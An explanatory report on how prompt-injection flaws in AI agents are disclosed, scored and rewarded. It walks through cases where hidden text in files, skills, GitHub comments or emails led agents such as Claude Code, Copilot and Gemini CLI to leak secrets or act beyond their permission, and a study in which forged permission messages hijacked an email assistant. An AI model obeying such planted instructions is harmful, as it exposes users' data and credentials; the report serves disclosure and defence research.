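The compromise works partly because researchers can always abandon it. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which is addressed to US government agencies, notes that anyone who knows of a flaw can publish it "at any time". A long delay can also be unsafe, since criminals may find the flaw independently. But the compromise assumes that a fix is coming. If none is, waiting 90 days only postpones the harm, and the old argument between the two camps resumes.

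An even older principle concerns what a maker can safely reveal about a design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace the whole system.

Some safeguards for agents meet this standard. If ordinary software lets an email assistant write only to approved addresses, an attacker gains little by knowing the rule. A classifier that detects hostile wording does not meet the standard, because an attacker with a copy could try thousands of wordings in private and send one that passes. A company therefore has good security reasons to publish its permission rules in full but keep its classifier's settings private. Customers can reasonably put more trust in a safeguard that its developer can describe without weakening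 it.

### One bug or a whole class?

A CVE record describes a particular flaw, and some prompt injections fit that format easily. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 up to the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A GitLab customer could compare those numbers with the installed version to see whether to update.

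Nobody can write an equally precise record for a model that sometimes obeys hidden text. The research centre CSET explains that data shapes a machine-learning model more than a programmer's logic does, so the model's vulnerabilities are often harder to pinpoint, although they can be easy to exploit. An engineer can point to the line of code that exposed the webmail attachments, but no such line explains why an agent forwards a tax return. Retraining the agent against one injection also changes how it responds to others.

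NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs exist for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and that models rarely have any. According to NVIDIA, most attacks neither make a model fail at its intended function in a way that breaches security nor exploit a problem specific to that model, so a CVE would only repeat that models are susceptible to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the poisoned model is a distinct file that users can identify and remove.

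NVIDIA compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes it unsafe text. The comparison supports NVIDIA's case less than it seems to, because application developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, while those who build on a language model have no equivalent. If every CVE is assigned to the application, the blame falls on a business that may have had no way to make the model safe, and the company that trained the model has nothing to record. NVIDIA also develops models, so it benefits from a narrow rule on when a model can receive a CVE.

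The CVE Program leans toward NVIDIA's position but is less strict. Its AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models, and was drafting guidance on when a prompt injection should get a CVE number. Under the program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, which would exclude most new wordings that get past a classifier. But the rules also forbid refusing a number solely because the product uses AI. If a numbering authority can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem under a common name.

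### Attacks that work one time in twenty

Triage depends on seeing the flaw for oneself. Open-source maintainers at the July forum, already overloaded with AI-written reports, asked for short submissions with enough evidence to reproduce the problem. A researcher who reports the webmail flaw can satisfy them with one web address. An injection that works one time in 20 is harder to demonstrate. A triage team that tries it ten times will see nothing about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and may close a genuine report as a false alarm. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the team needs *n* attempts, where

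1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n = 59.

Checking the repair takes longer. If the attack fails 59 times in a row after retraining, the team can be 95% confident only that its success rate is now below one in 20. Confirming a tenfold improvement, to one in 200, would take about 600 straight failures, assuming that the attempts are independent. A useful report of an injection, and the note that closes it, would therefore both give the number of attempts and successes along with the injected text.

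Severity scores lose the same information. CVSS offers only two values for the difficulty of an attack, low and high. GitLab's injection is rated as high difficulty, but an attack that works one time in 20 and one that works one time in 2,000 could both get that rating. The damage is just as hard to score for a model in general, because it depends on whether the agent can read a payroll system or only a recipe site. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes scores that change over time and measures of impact specific to AI. Either might help, but a score would still have to refer to a stated product with stated permissions.

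### Whose flaw, and in which version?

A developer who receives a report also has to work out which system the researcher attacked. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and the user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

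Even a careful researcher could name the wrong model in a report, because an older model answers some of the requests sent to Claude Fable 5.1.

The greater difficulty is that an injection written for one company's agent may also work on a competitor's. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. Developers who receive a report don't normally pass it on. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one system is not checking whether other vendors' products share the same structural weakness.

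The CVE rules for shared flaws produce odd results here. Products that share vulnerable code get one CVE number, while products with separate code should get separate numbers, so an email that fools models from six companies might need six. If many businesses build on one model, the count depends on whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each product that uses the model insecurely gets its own number. If not, one number covers them all. Researchers have not agreed on whether a secure way exists for an agent with all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Meta's rule implies that the secure way is to remove one of the properties.

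Before AI agents were on sale, the CERT Coordination Center issued a public note, VU#425163, warning that an attacker can make any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, give wrong answers. The centre then asked whom it should contact. The inventors of the method could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products affected. The centre concluded that the usual model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix a flaw, may not suit some problems in machine learning. But the note shows that a security body can warn publicly about a whole class of systems without waiting for a responsible vendor or a fix.

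### When a patch does not end the matter

Fixes for agents can reach users faster than fixes for a lot of older software. Online services can often deliver a repair to most customers quickly, as the CERT Coordination Center observes, whereas the owner of an internet-connected appliance may have to install new firmware or replace the device. Once OpenAI has retrained its browser agent, it doesn't have to persuade users to download a patch.

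The company can't say that the attack no longer works, because the same instruction may succeed again when reworded, translated or placed in a calendar invitation. Later training can also undo some of the gain, as OpenAI's connector results showed. Under the CVE rules, a weakness that remains after an incomplete fix may count as a new vulnerability or stay under the old number. For injections, that choice would come up after almost every round of training.

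Other software can also have flaws that are never fixed. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported a security specialist's advice that leaders should be ready to argue that "not patching something, ever, is an option". Under the CVE rules, an authority should assign a number to a flaw whether or not a fix is available. A company can keep a short list of old bugs it has decided to tolerate, but prompt injection differs in scale because the tolerated flaw is in the component that makes all the agent's decisions.

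### Older practices that fit better

The CVE rules already deal with some dangers that no maker can remove. A physical attack on a device does not normally count as a vulnerability unless the maker has claimed to protect against it. Flooding a website with traffic does not count either, though failing to install common defences against it may. A similar rule would work for agents. A model's general susceptibility to manipulation would not get a CVE number, but a product that let the model email strangers without any check could.

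Under this approach, a company's promises help determine what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". Microsoft promised to defend its Windows agent's workspace but not the model, so a researcher who breaks out of the workspace has clearly found a vulnerability, while one who manipulates the model may not have. A company could exploit this by promising as little as possible and treating every successful injection as a limit it has already admitted. The word "implicit" offers some protection against this, because users can reasonably expect an assistant not to send their tax return to a stranger, whatever its help page warns.

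A published threat model makes these promises specific. It describes who might attack, what they control, what they want and which of their attacks the product should stop. For the inbox agent, it might assume that anyone can email the user and that some emails will fool the model, but still require that the agent never send an attachment to a new address without approval. Outsiders could test that requirement directly. Google's account of Chrome comes close to such a threat model. The CERT Coordination Center had seen makers of connected devices badly underestimate how hostile the internet is, and expected makers of AI products to do the same.

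A company can add a statement of residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when every safeguard works as designed. Such a statement serves most of the purposes that ISO gives for disclosure. These include helping users protect their data, assess risk and choose where to spend money on defence, and none of them depends on a patch. CISA advises makers not to assume that customers have followed the recommended precautions when judging how serious a flaw is. By that standard, a developer that advises people to use its agent logged out should also state the risk for people who stay logged in.

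Agent companies could report injections the way email providers and security firms report phishing. Those firms publish how many fraudulent emails they see, what share they block and which tricks are becoming more common, rather than giving each email an entry in a vulnerability catalogue. The agent companies' published rates come almost entirely from tests, so customers would learn something new if the companies also regularly reported how many injections their products encountered in real use and how many succeeded.

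Memory-safety errors, which let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, are tracked both individually and as a class. Each error can have its own CVE, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) groups it with others of the same type. CISA wants software makers to show senior leaders how often each class recurs and to plan its elimination. Prompt injection has its own CWE entry, number 1427, according to which there is often "no way for the model to differentiate" hostile instructions from others, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*. But CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* warns that indirect injection may belong under a different entry, so anyone who counts only the cases under 1427 could miss the form that matters most for agents. Developers can eliminate most memory errors by switching to a safer programming language, whereas a company can track whether prompt injection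 is declining but cannot yet set a date for eliminating it.

### Proposals to adapt the process

The most developed proposals keep the private report and the coordinator but no longer require a neat, fixable bug. Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and shared infrastructure, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Zhu and colleagues had also argued that researchers who test AI systems in good faith deserve legal protection, and that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security ones. CISA now suggests wording for such protection, in which a company promises to authorise research that follows its policy and not to sue over it.

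The practical result is FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting any "flaw", which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The definition does not require a patch. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and shows only the questions relevant to each case. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. FLARE-AI reports are machine-readable, so one submission can go to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

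That addresses the problem of transferable attacks more directly than a CVE does. Reports can also reach the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can look for the same weakness elsewhere and issue CVE numbers or general warnings. But when the tool launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. The tool also can't make a developer act on a report.

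In *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute propose principles for programmes in which outsiders report ways around an AI system's safeguards. According to Professional Security, they warn that a company that starts one without suitable internal processes might mishandle the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each took to respond. Their proposal concerns jailbreaks, but the clearinghouse could also handle reports of a hidden instruction that works on several agents.

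Other proposals would change the system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, describes a card that a company updates with every version of a product. The card would list known hazards, the likelihood of each, the safeguard meant to contain it, and the changes since the last version. Each hazard would have an identifier similar to a CVE number. Software would generate the card, so that a customer's systems could refuse an update whose card lists a hazard without a safeguard.

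In their worked example, users of a fictional health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard the identifier ASH-2025-0142, makes a separate checking model more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the chatbot's instructions. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, whose log records the change, so a customer could see what went wrong, what the company did and when.

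The example also shows why a log of fixes can mislead. Both repairs make the failure less likely but don't rule it out, since users may find another framing. The fictional safety team recognises the problem as a new variant of a known hazard but gives it a new number. A log of injections kept this way could become a long list of closed entries while the risk stayed the same. A more useful log would keep one permanent entry for indirect injection on each surface and record the attack success rate on the same test at every version. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also admit that letting companies issue their own identifiers could produce overlaps and confusion, and they would prefer a central body.

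### Objections and replies

NVIDIA's main practical objection is that records of model behaviour would add noise. The people who process CVEs already have too much to read. At the July forum, participants described duplicate reports, false positives and invented findings from AI tools. A separate CVE number for every successful wording would make this much worse, but one entry per class and product would not. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum that growth in the catalogue is not a disaster in itself, because CVE exists to name flaws.

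Lawyers may object to any written record of a hazard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could "help plaintiffs establish negligence". Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that secrecy also causes problems, such as wary customers and closer attention from regulators. This commercial argument won't reassure a company that expects to be sued. Having an independent coordinator hold the reports might do more to get hazards documented, since a record would then exist even if the company ignored them.

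The most serious concern about disclosure is that attackers can learn from it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point to open-source software, where wider scrutiny led to faster repairs despite early critics' fears that published code would help criminals. They recommend "open design and closed exploit details", meaning that a company publishes its design, test methods and the general hazards, but shares the exact attack texts and filter thresholds only with trusted parties. Similarly, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full jailbreak prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

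The open-source precedent is only partly reassuring, because it relied on bugs being patched. A published bug becomes less useful to criminals as users install the patch, but a published injection technique may keep working when reworded, including on products whose makers never heard of it. Withholding the exact text also protects less than it used to. OpenAI's automated attackers can already invent and refine injections, so a criminal with a capable model may need only a description of the idea, which is much the same information defenders need to test their own agents.

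Warning all the affected companies first would help, but CISA notes that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. A researcher whose injection works on a dozen agents must either tell a few companies and leave the rest exposed, or tell them all and risk an early leak. A fixed publication date limits the risk of a leak because the companies have to keep the secret only until then. But some companies will still be vulnerable when the description is published, so the advisory should list the permissions their customers should switch off in the meantime.

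## What happens when an outsider reports a way to manipulate an agent?

Companies usually accept a report that shows an agent stealing another person's data or acting on that person's behalf, but they often reject one that shows only a model following the wrong instructions. Even when a company accepts a report and pays for it, it may not tell its customers. By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid for a report of much the same attack on their coding agents, and none had issued a CVE or a public advisory.

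The company first decides whether its rules cover the report and whether its staff can reproduce the attack. It then has to decide whether the flaw is in the model or in the product around it. Only flaws in the product can be fully fixed. This decision affects the fix, what the company pays the reporter and what it tells customers.

### What the bounty rules cover

OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about prompt injection. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing programme for security flaws. The new programme accepts reports of problems that cause real harm even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which a third party's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The supplier's email that gets an agent to send out a tax return would qualify.

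Jailbreaks are outside the programme, though OpenAI runs private campaigns on a few dangerous kinds, such as those involving biological risks. It does not pay for getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that any search engine would find. Its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme should still reach the right team. For harms not on its list, OpenAI may still pay if the researcher can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which favours flaws that can be patched.

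Google's rules are easier to misread. In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists qualifying examples that include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that emails a summary of someone's messages to an attacker.

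The two accounts are compatible because Google judges an injection by its result. If the injection only changes what the model says, Google treats it as a content problem, which it wants to hear about but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle. If the injection unlocks someone else's door, Google treats it as a security problem. The most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google introduced these categories after admitting that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

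Microsoft also rates injections by what they let an attacker do, using a published scale. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to important. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker", such as when people trick their own assistant into revealing files they could already access.

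The category of a finding affects what Microsoft pays for it. Microsoft puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", for which the highest standard award is $8,000. Information disclosure earns up to $12,000 and code injection up to $30,000. A submission that fits several categories gets the highest award, so a researcher who uses prompt injection to leak data does better to report it as a data leak than as an injection.

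Two other exclusions in the Copilot rules are much broader. Microsoft may decline to pay for flaws "already known to the wider security community", and for categories of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Read literally, either could exclude every prompt injection. Microsoft can't intend that, since it has a severity rating for prompt injections, but it keeps the right to reject any submission at its sole discretion. Microsoft also directs researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A researcher who has manipulated Copilot may not know whether the model or Microsoft's software is at fault, and OpenAI's programme is for OpenAI's own products.

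Anthropic's main bounty rules do not mention prompt injection. The version of 7 May 2026 limits the programme to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. An injection that steals a file involves both a bad model response and surrounding code that lets the file leave. These rules matter more now that Anthropic has closed its earlier disclosure programme to new reports and sends everyone to the bounty.

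Anthropic has a separate programme for the model, but it wouldn't help someone who had hijacked a mailbox. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to answer a wide range of harmful questions, in this case about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic has paid for injections through separate live contests, but these run only when the company organises them.

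### Getting the attack to work again

A company can still reject an in-scope report if its staff can't reproduce the attack. Anthropic won't pay for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce it. OpenAI requires prompt injections to work "at least 50% of the time". This spares its staff from investigating flukes and gives them a repeatable attack for testing a fix. An attack that works one time in 20 would not qualify, even if it did serious damage.

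Criminals don't have to meet such a threshold, because they lose almost nothing when an email fails. The rule also rewards reliable attacks while training is making them rarer. As agents improve, more of the remaining danger is likely to come from injections that work too rarely to qualify. A researcher could still argue that such an attack falls under OpenAI's broader heading for other harmful actions by agents, which requires "plausible and material harm" but no minimum success rate.

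OpenAI's announcement also gives no number of attempts, which matters near the threshold. Suppose an attack works exactly half the time and the company tries it ten times. The chance of seeing fewer than five successes is

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) / 2¹⁰ = 386/1,024 ≈ 0.38.

The company would therefore wrongly reject this attack more than a third of the time. It would also wrongly accept about 15% of attacks that work only 30% of the time. With 100 attempts, both errors would be much less common for attacks with success rates well away from 50%, but whether the company accepted an attack right at the threshold would still depend largely on luck.

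### Is the model at fault, or the product?

In late 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger (also known as Wunderwuzzi) showed that hidden instructions could make Claude collect a user's private data and upload it to an attacker's Anthropic account, even though Anthropic had restricted Claude's network access. Anthropic first classified the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Anthropic told users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. It later acknowledged that reports of this kind of data theft are in scope.

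Anthropic's first classification had some basis, because the attack began with Claude following instructions it should have ignored. But the company can prevent the theft without making Claude any better at recognising injections, because it controls where its product can send files and can block the route used.

In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor found that a planted file could make Cowork send out confidential documents by a similar route, without anyone's approval. The file posed as a "skill", a document that teaches Claude how to do a task. As VentureBeat reported, the data went out through Anthropic's own API, whose address Cowork's restrictions allowed. The attack worked on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable, so choosing the stronger model would not have protected the user. A tighter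 limit on uploads might have prevented the leak.

Companies are most willing to issue a CVE when they can name the part of the product that let a manipulated model do harm. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an injection, which Rehberger reported in May 2025, that could make Claude Code leak data. The tool normally asked before running a command, but it ran a short list of commands without asking, and some of these could send data to an outside server. Rehberger proposed removing them from the list. The finding became CVE-2025-55284. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* collects a series of Rehberger's posts, including one about an injection that could make GitHub Copilot edit a configuration file and then run an attacker's code. That finding became CVE-2025-53773.

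One number was assigned for a problem with a list of commands, and the other for a file that the agent should not have been free to change. Neither was assigned because a model can be fooled. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, also received a number, and it matches Microsoft's description of a critical injection because it needed no click.

The Salt Labs report on Manus in autumn 2026 shows how the same test can produce a weak finding and then a strong one. Manus stopped when it encountered the plain version of the hidden instructions, so a company could fairly say that its protection had worked. The disguised version then ran as code on a server. The researchers called this "a clear security boundary violation", according to TechRadar, and reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme.

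Some ways of manipulating an agent don't involve fooling the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude's extension has nine built-in tasks that start with a click, and it didn't check whether the click came from a person. Training the model to resist prompt injections wouldn't fix this, because Claude was carrying out a task that its own extension had requested. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of four reports on agents that appeared within about ten days.

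Brave, by contrast, found a specific flaw in some AI browsers that was also evidence of a limit all such browsers share. After its first report on Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025, Brave's security team found that Comet and other AI browsers could also pick up instructions from screenshots that looked normal to people. Brave concluded, in a passage that Willison quoted, that indirect injection is "not an isolated issue, but a systemic challenge" for such browsers. A company can fix how its browser handles screenshots and still be vulnerable to other hidden instructions.

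### One attack on three coding agents

The sharpest disagreement over this line came in April 2026, when the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he had worked on with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It affected three agents that work in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a software project: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

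Outsiders can submit proposed changes, comments and problem reports to a public software project. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot read this text while they had access to the project's passwords and keys, so hostile instructions in a title or comment could make them reveal those secrets. With Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the attack started automatically. With Copilot, somebody on the project first had to assign the hostile report to the agent, but the instructions in it were invisible on the page. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the companies behind all three agents confirmed the findings.

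Anthropic received its report in October 2025. It asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub credentials, learned that it could, and raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. In November it paid $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the report it received a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. In March 2026 GitHub paid $500, said the work had "sparked some great internal discussions", and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

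In August, the security firm Novee presented another set of attacks on coding agents at the Black Hat conference. These also began with a report that a stranger posted to a GitHub project. The projects were Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own, and they used the companies' default settings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes responses quite different from those in April.

| Company | Response to Guan's report | Response to Novee's report |
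|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocked one tool and updated its documentation; paid $100; no CVE | Released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
| Google | Added warnings to the agent's instructions; paid $1,337; no CVE | Rated the flaw 10.0 and changed what the agent trusts when it runs unattended |
| GitHub | Called it a known architectural limitation; paid $500; no CVE | Not among the companies tested |
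| OpenAI | Not among the companies tested | Separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the risk |

Novee said the faults were in the harness around the model, which may have made it harder to deny that the product was flawed. The attacks also put the companies' own projects at risk. But Guan's attack had also run commands and stolen credentials, so the difference in damage doesn't fully explain why Anthropic issued a number in one case and not the other. The criticism in April may have had some effect too.

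Guan was not satisfied with the fixes. Google added warnings but left the Gemini agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of limiting its reviewing agent to the few it needed, and Guan expected a reworded attack to succeed. This is plausible, but Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

The payments look odd next to the severity scores. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4, the same amount its May 2026 rules offer for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. Microsoft was stricter in a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, which excluded flaws it had dealt with "via product documentation updates, without change to product code". Under rules like these, a researcher's payment depends partly on the remedy the company chooses, and the company pays less if it warns users rather than changing its product.

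### What users find out

A CVE in April could have helped customers who had installed an older version of Anthropic's or Google's tool. Many companies run scanners that compare their software with the CVE catalogue, and these cannot flag a flaw that has no entry. The Next Web pointed out that security teams had nothing to track without a CVE or an advisory. Anthropic's updated documentation could help new users, but customers who had set up the tool months earlier had little reason to reread it.

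OpenAI's response to Novee left a similar gap. OpenAI made its own project safer, and its documentation now treats the file that carried the hostile instructions as untrusted. Novee warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. To find out, they have to notice the documentation change and work out that it applies to them.

Researchers often tell the public about a flaw themselves, and bounty rules affect when they can. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. It also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to credit the researcher in any public disclosure it makes, but it doesn't promise to disclose the flaw. Anthropic lets researchers report a similar flaw to other companies, which is useful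 when one injection works on several agents.

Even when a flaw is undisputed, outsiders can have trouble tracking how the company handles it. Guan also found a fault in the filter that limits which sites Claude Code can contact. The filter and the operating system could read the same address differently, so the tool might connect to a site that its user had not allowed. The fault was present from October 2025 until a new version fixed it in April 2026, according to SecurityWeek, and Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate. Duplicates are common in bug bounties, and companies normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. But the earlier report is usually private, so neither the second researcher nor a customer can see how long the company has known about the flaw.

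Companies sometimes publish the types of findings they won't pay for. In November 2025, Google's bounty page for Antigravity, its coding tool, listed data theft and code execution through injections into the browser agent as "known issues". Willison noted that such findings earned no reward while Google worked on a fix. Seven weeks earlier, Google had given data theft by injection as an example of what its new AI programme would reward. Anyone who found the list could still learn from it that an injection could steal data or run code in Antigravity, which is far more specific than a warning that no agent is immune. But the list was of limited use as a public warning because it was on a page for bug hunters that most users don't read.

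### Why companies call a finding known behaviour

In January 2026, Microsoft explained why it had rejected several findings about Copilot, after a researcher complained about the rejections. One finding was that a user could get around Copilot's limits on file types by re-encoding a forbidden file. Microsoft said the reports fell outside its published criteria, and that a finding can do so if it crosses no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment or reveals only low-privilege information. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) summarises the dispute, which BleepingComputer first reported. Some other researchers partly agreed with Microsoft. They called the findings vulnerabilities, but saw them as ordinary failures to check input and thought it wrong to demand a separate fix for each.

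The outsider and the company can both test whether an attack crossed a security boundary. If an email makes an agent read a folder it has no permission to open, the company must explain why its permissions failed. But a hijacked agent can still do serious harm within its permissions. Microsoft's severity scale covers such cases because it rates the harm to the victim, so it is a better guide than the boundary test alone.

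Google's older rules for reporting abuse risks, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, offered another reason. They say a security vulnerability needs a fix, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". An email agent, for example, has to read messages from strangers. According to the rules, such features still need protections against large-scale exploitation.

Companies also prefer one broad repair to hundreds of small ones. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a general fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompts. It still welcomed reports of these attacks but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. This approach saves money and may produce a better repair than blocking one wording at a time, but it also removes much of the incentive to look for these attacks while users are still exposed to them. Neither Anthropic's notice nor Microsoft's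 clause on broad mitigations sets a deadline for the repair.

Researchers object that companies use general admissions about models to dismiss specific flaws, and GitHub's reply to Guan is the clearest example. Guan agreed that the problem was architectural and wrote that "the prompt injection here is not a bug", since the agent's job is to read text from strangers. But Guan blamed the decision to give agents powerful tools and secret keys in the same place where they read that text. GitHub can't guarantee that a model will never obey a hidden comment, but it can choose which keys the agent holds while reading one. Admitting that models can be manipulated is therefore a good reply to a report that shows only that the model obeyed, but a poor reply if the report also shows what the product then allowed the model to do.

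The last reason concerns the user's own choices. In one mode, Claude Code edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under Anthropic's rules, this is "the responsibility of the user" who switched the mode on, not a vulnerability. In its documentation, Anthropic also makes users responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them. That is reasonable to ask of a programmer who can read the command, but Cowork is also for people who can't. Willison did not think it fair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

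## Do researchers accept what the companies say?

Most researchers accept the companies' main admission, that nobody knows how to make an agent fully resistant to manipulation. Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable". There is more disagreement about what companies should do as a result. Some critics think a company that admits this should not sell such agents, or should sell them with far fewer permissions. Others think publishing the weakness and steadily reducing it is useful in itself.

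### Why an agent may never be both safe and fully useful

The usual explanation for prompt injection is that a model receives instructions and data as one sequence. A new kind of model might not have that weakness. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes an argument that would apply even to a model that separated instructions from data perfectly.

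Their first premise is that the right action often depends on facts the agent learns from other people's text. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real. Ignoring all such statements would protect the agent from false approvals, but it would also make the agent disregard real ones.

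The second premise is that an attacker can invent whatever fact would make the action right. Here Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject and type, and by the conditions under which people may pass it on. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by posing as the user or citing a company policy that doesn't exist.

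The third premise is that the agent can't check every claim before it acts. Suppose an honest email and an attacker's email leave the agent with exactly the same evidence. The agent has to treat them alike, so it acts on each with the same probability, p. It makes a mistake with probability p if the email is an attack, and with probability 1 − p if the email is honest. Since

p + (1 − p) = 1,

at least one of these two errors has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always refuses will never fall for the attack, but it will block every honest request of that kind.

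The first two premises are hard to dispute. The conclusion depends mainly on the third, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. A reliable check can tell the two emails apart. In the refund example, the agent could look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an open-ended range of situations, while each check covers only some of them. This argument is plausible but informal, and it isn't part of the proof.

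The proof also sets no minimum for how often attacks succeed overall. The one-half figure applies only when the agent can't tell an attack from an honest request, which might happen with one email in ten or one in a million. The proof supports the claim that an agent relying on information it can't check will sometimes have to choose between safety and usefulness, but that claim is narrower than the paper's title. A human assistant who couldn't contact anyone would face the same choice. OpenAI's comparison with online scams fits attacks of this kind well, because the agent has believed a lie.

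Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested current models. They asked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do tasks that did not authorise it to send anything, such as summarising messages. A second copy of the model wrote emails meant to make the assistant reply anyway, and revised them after each failure. It had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, and succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The unrevised emails had succeeded in 0.67%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The best emails also worked on other models without changes, 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

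The experiment shows how badly an agent can judge a false claim, but much of this weakness looks fixable. The researchers had told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the simplest check. Ordinary software could also have exposed many of the forged messages by checking the copies of sent mail that a mailbox normally keeps. Most of the unauthorised replies were routine confirmations, which do less harm than forwarding a tax return.

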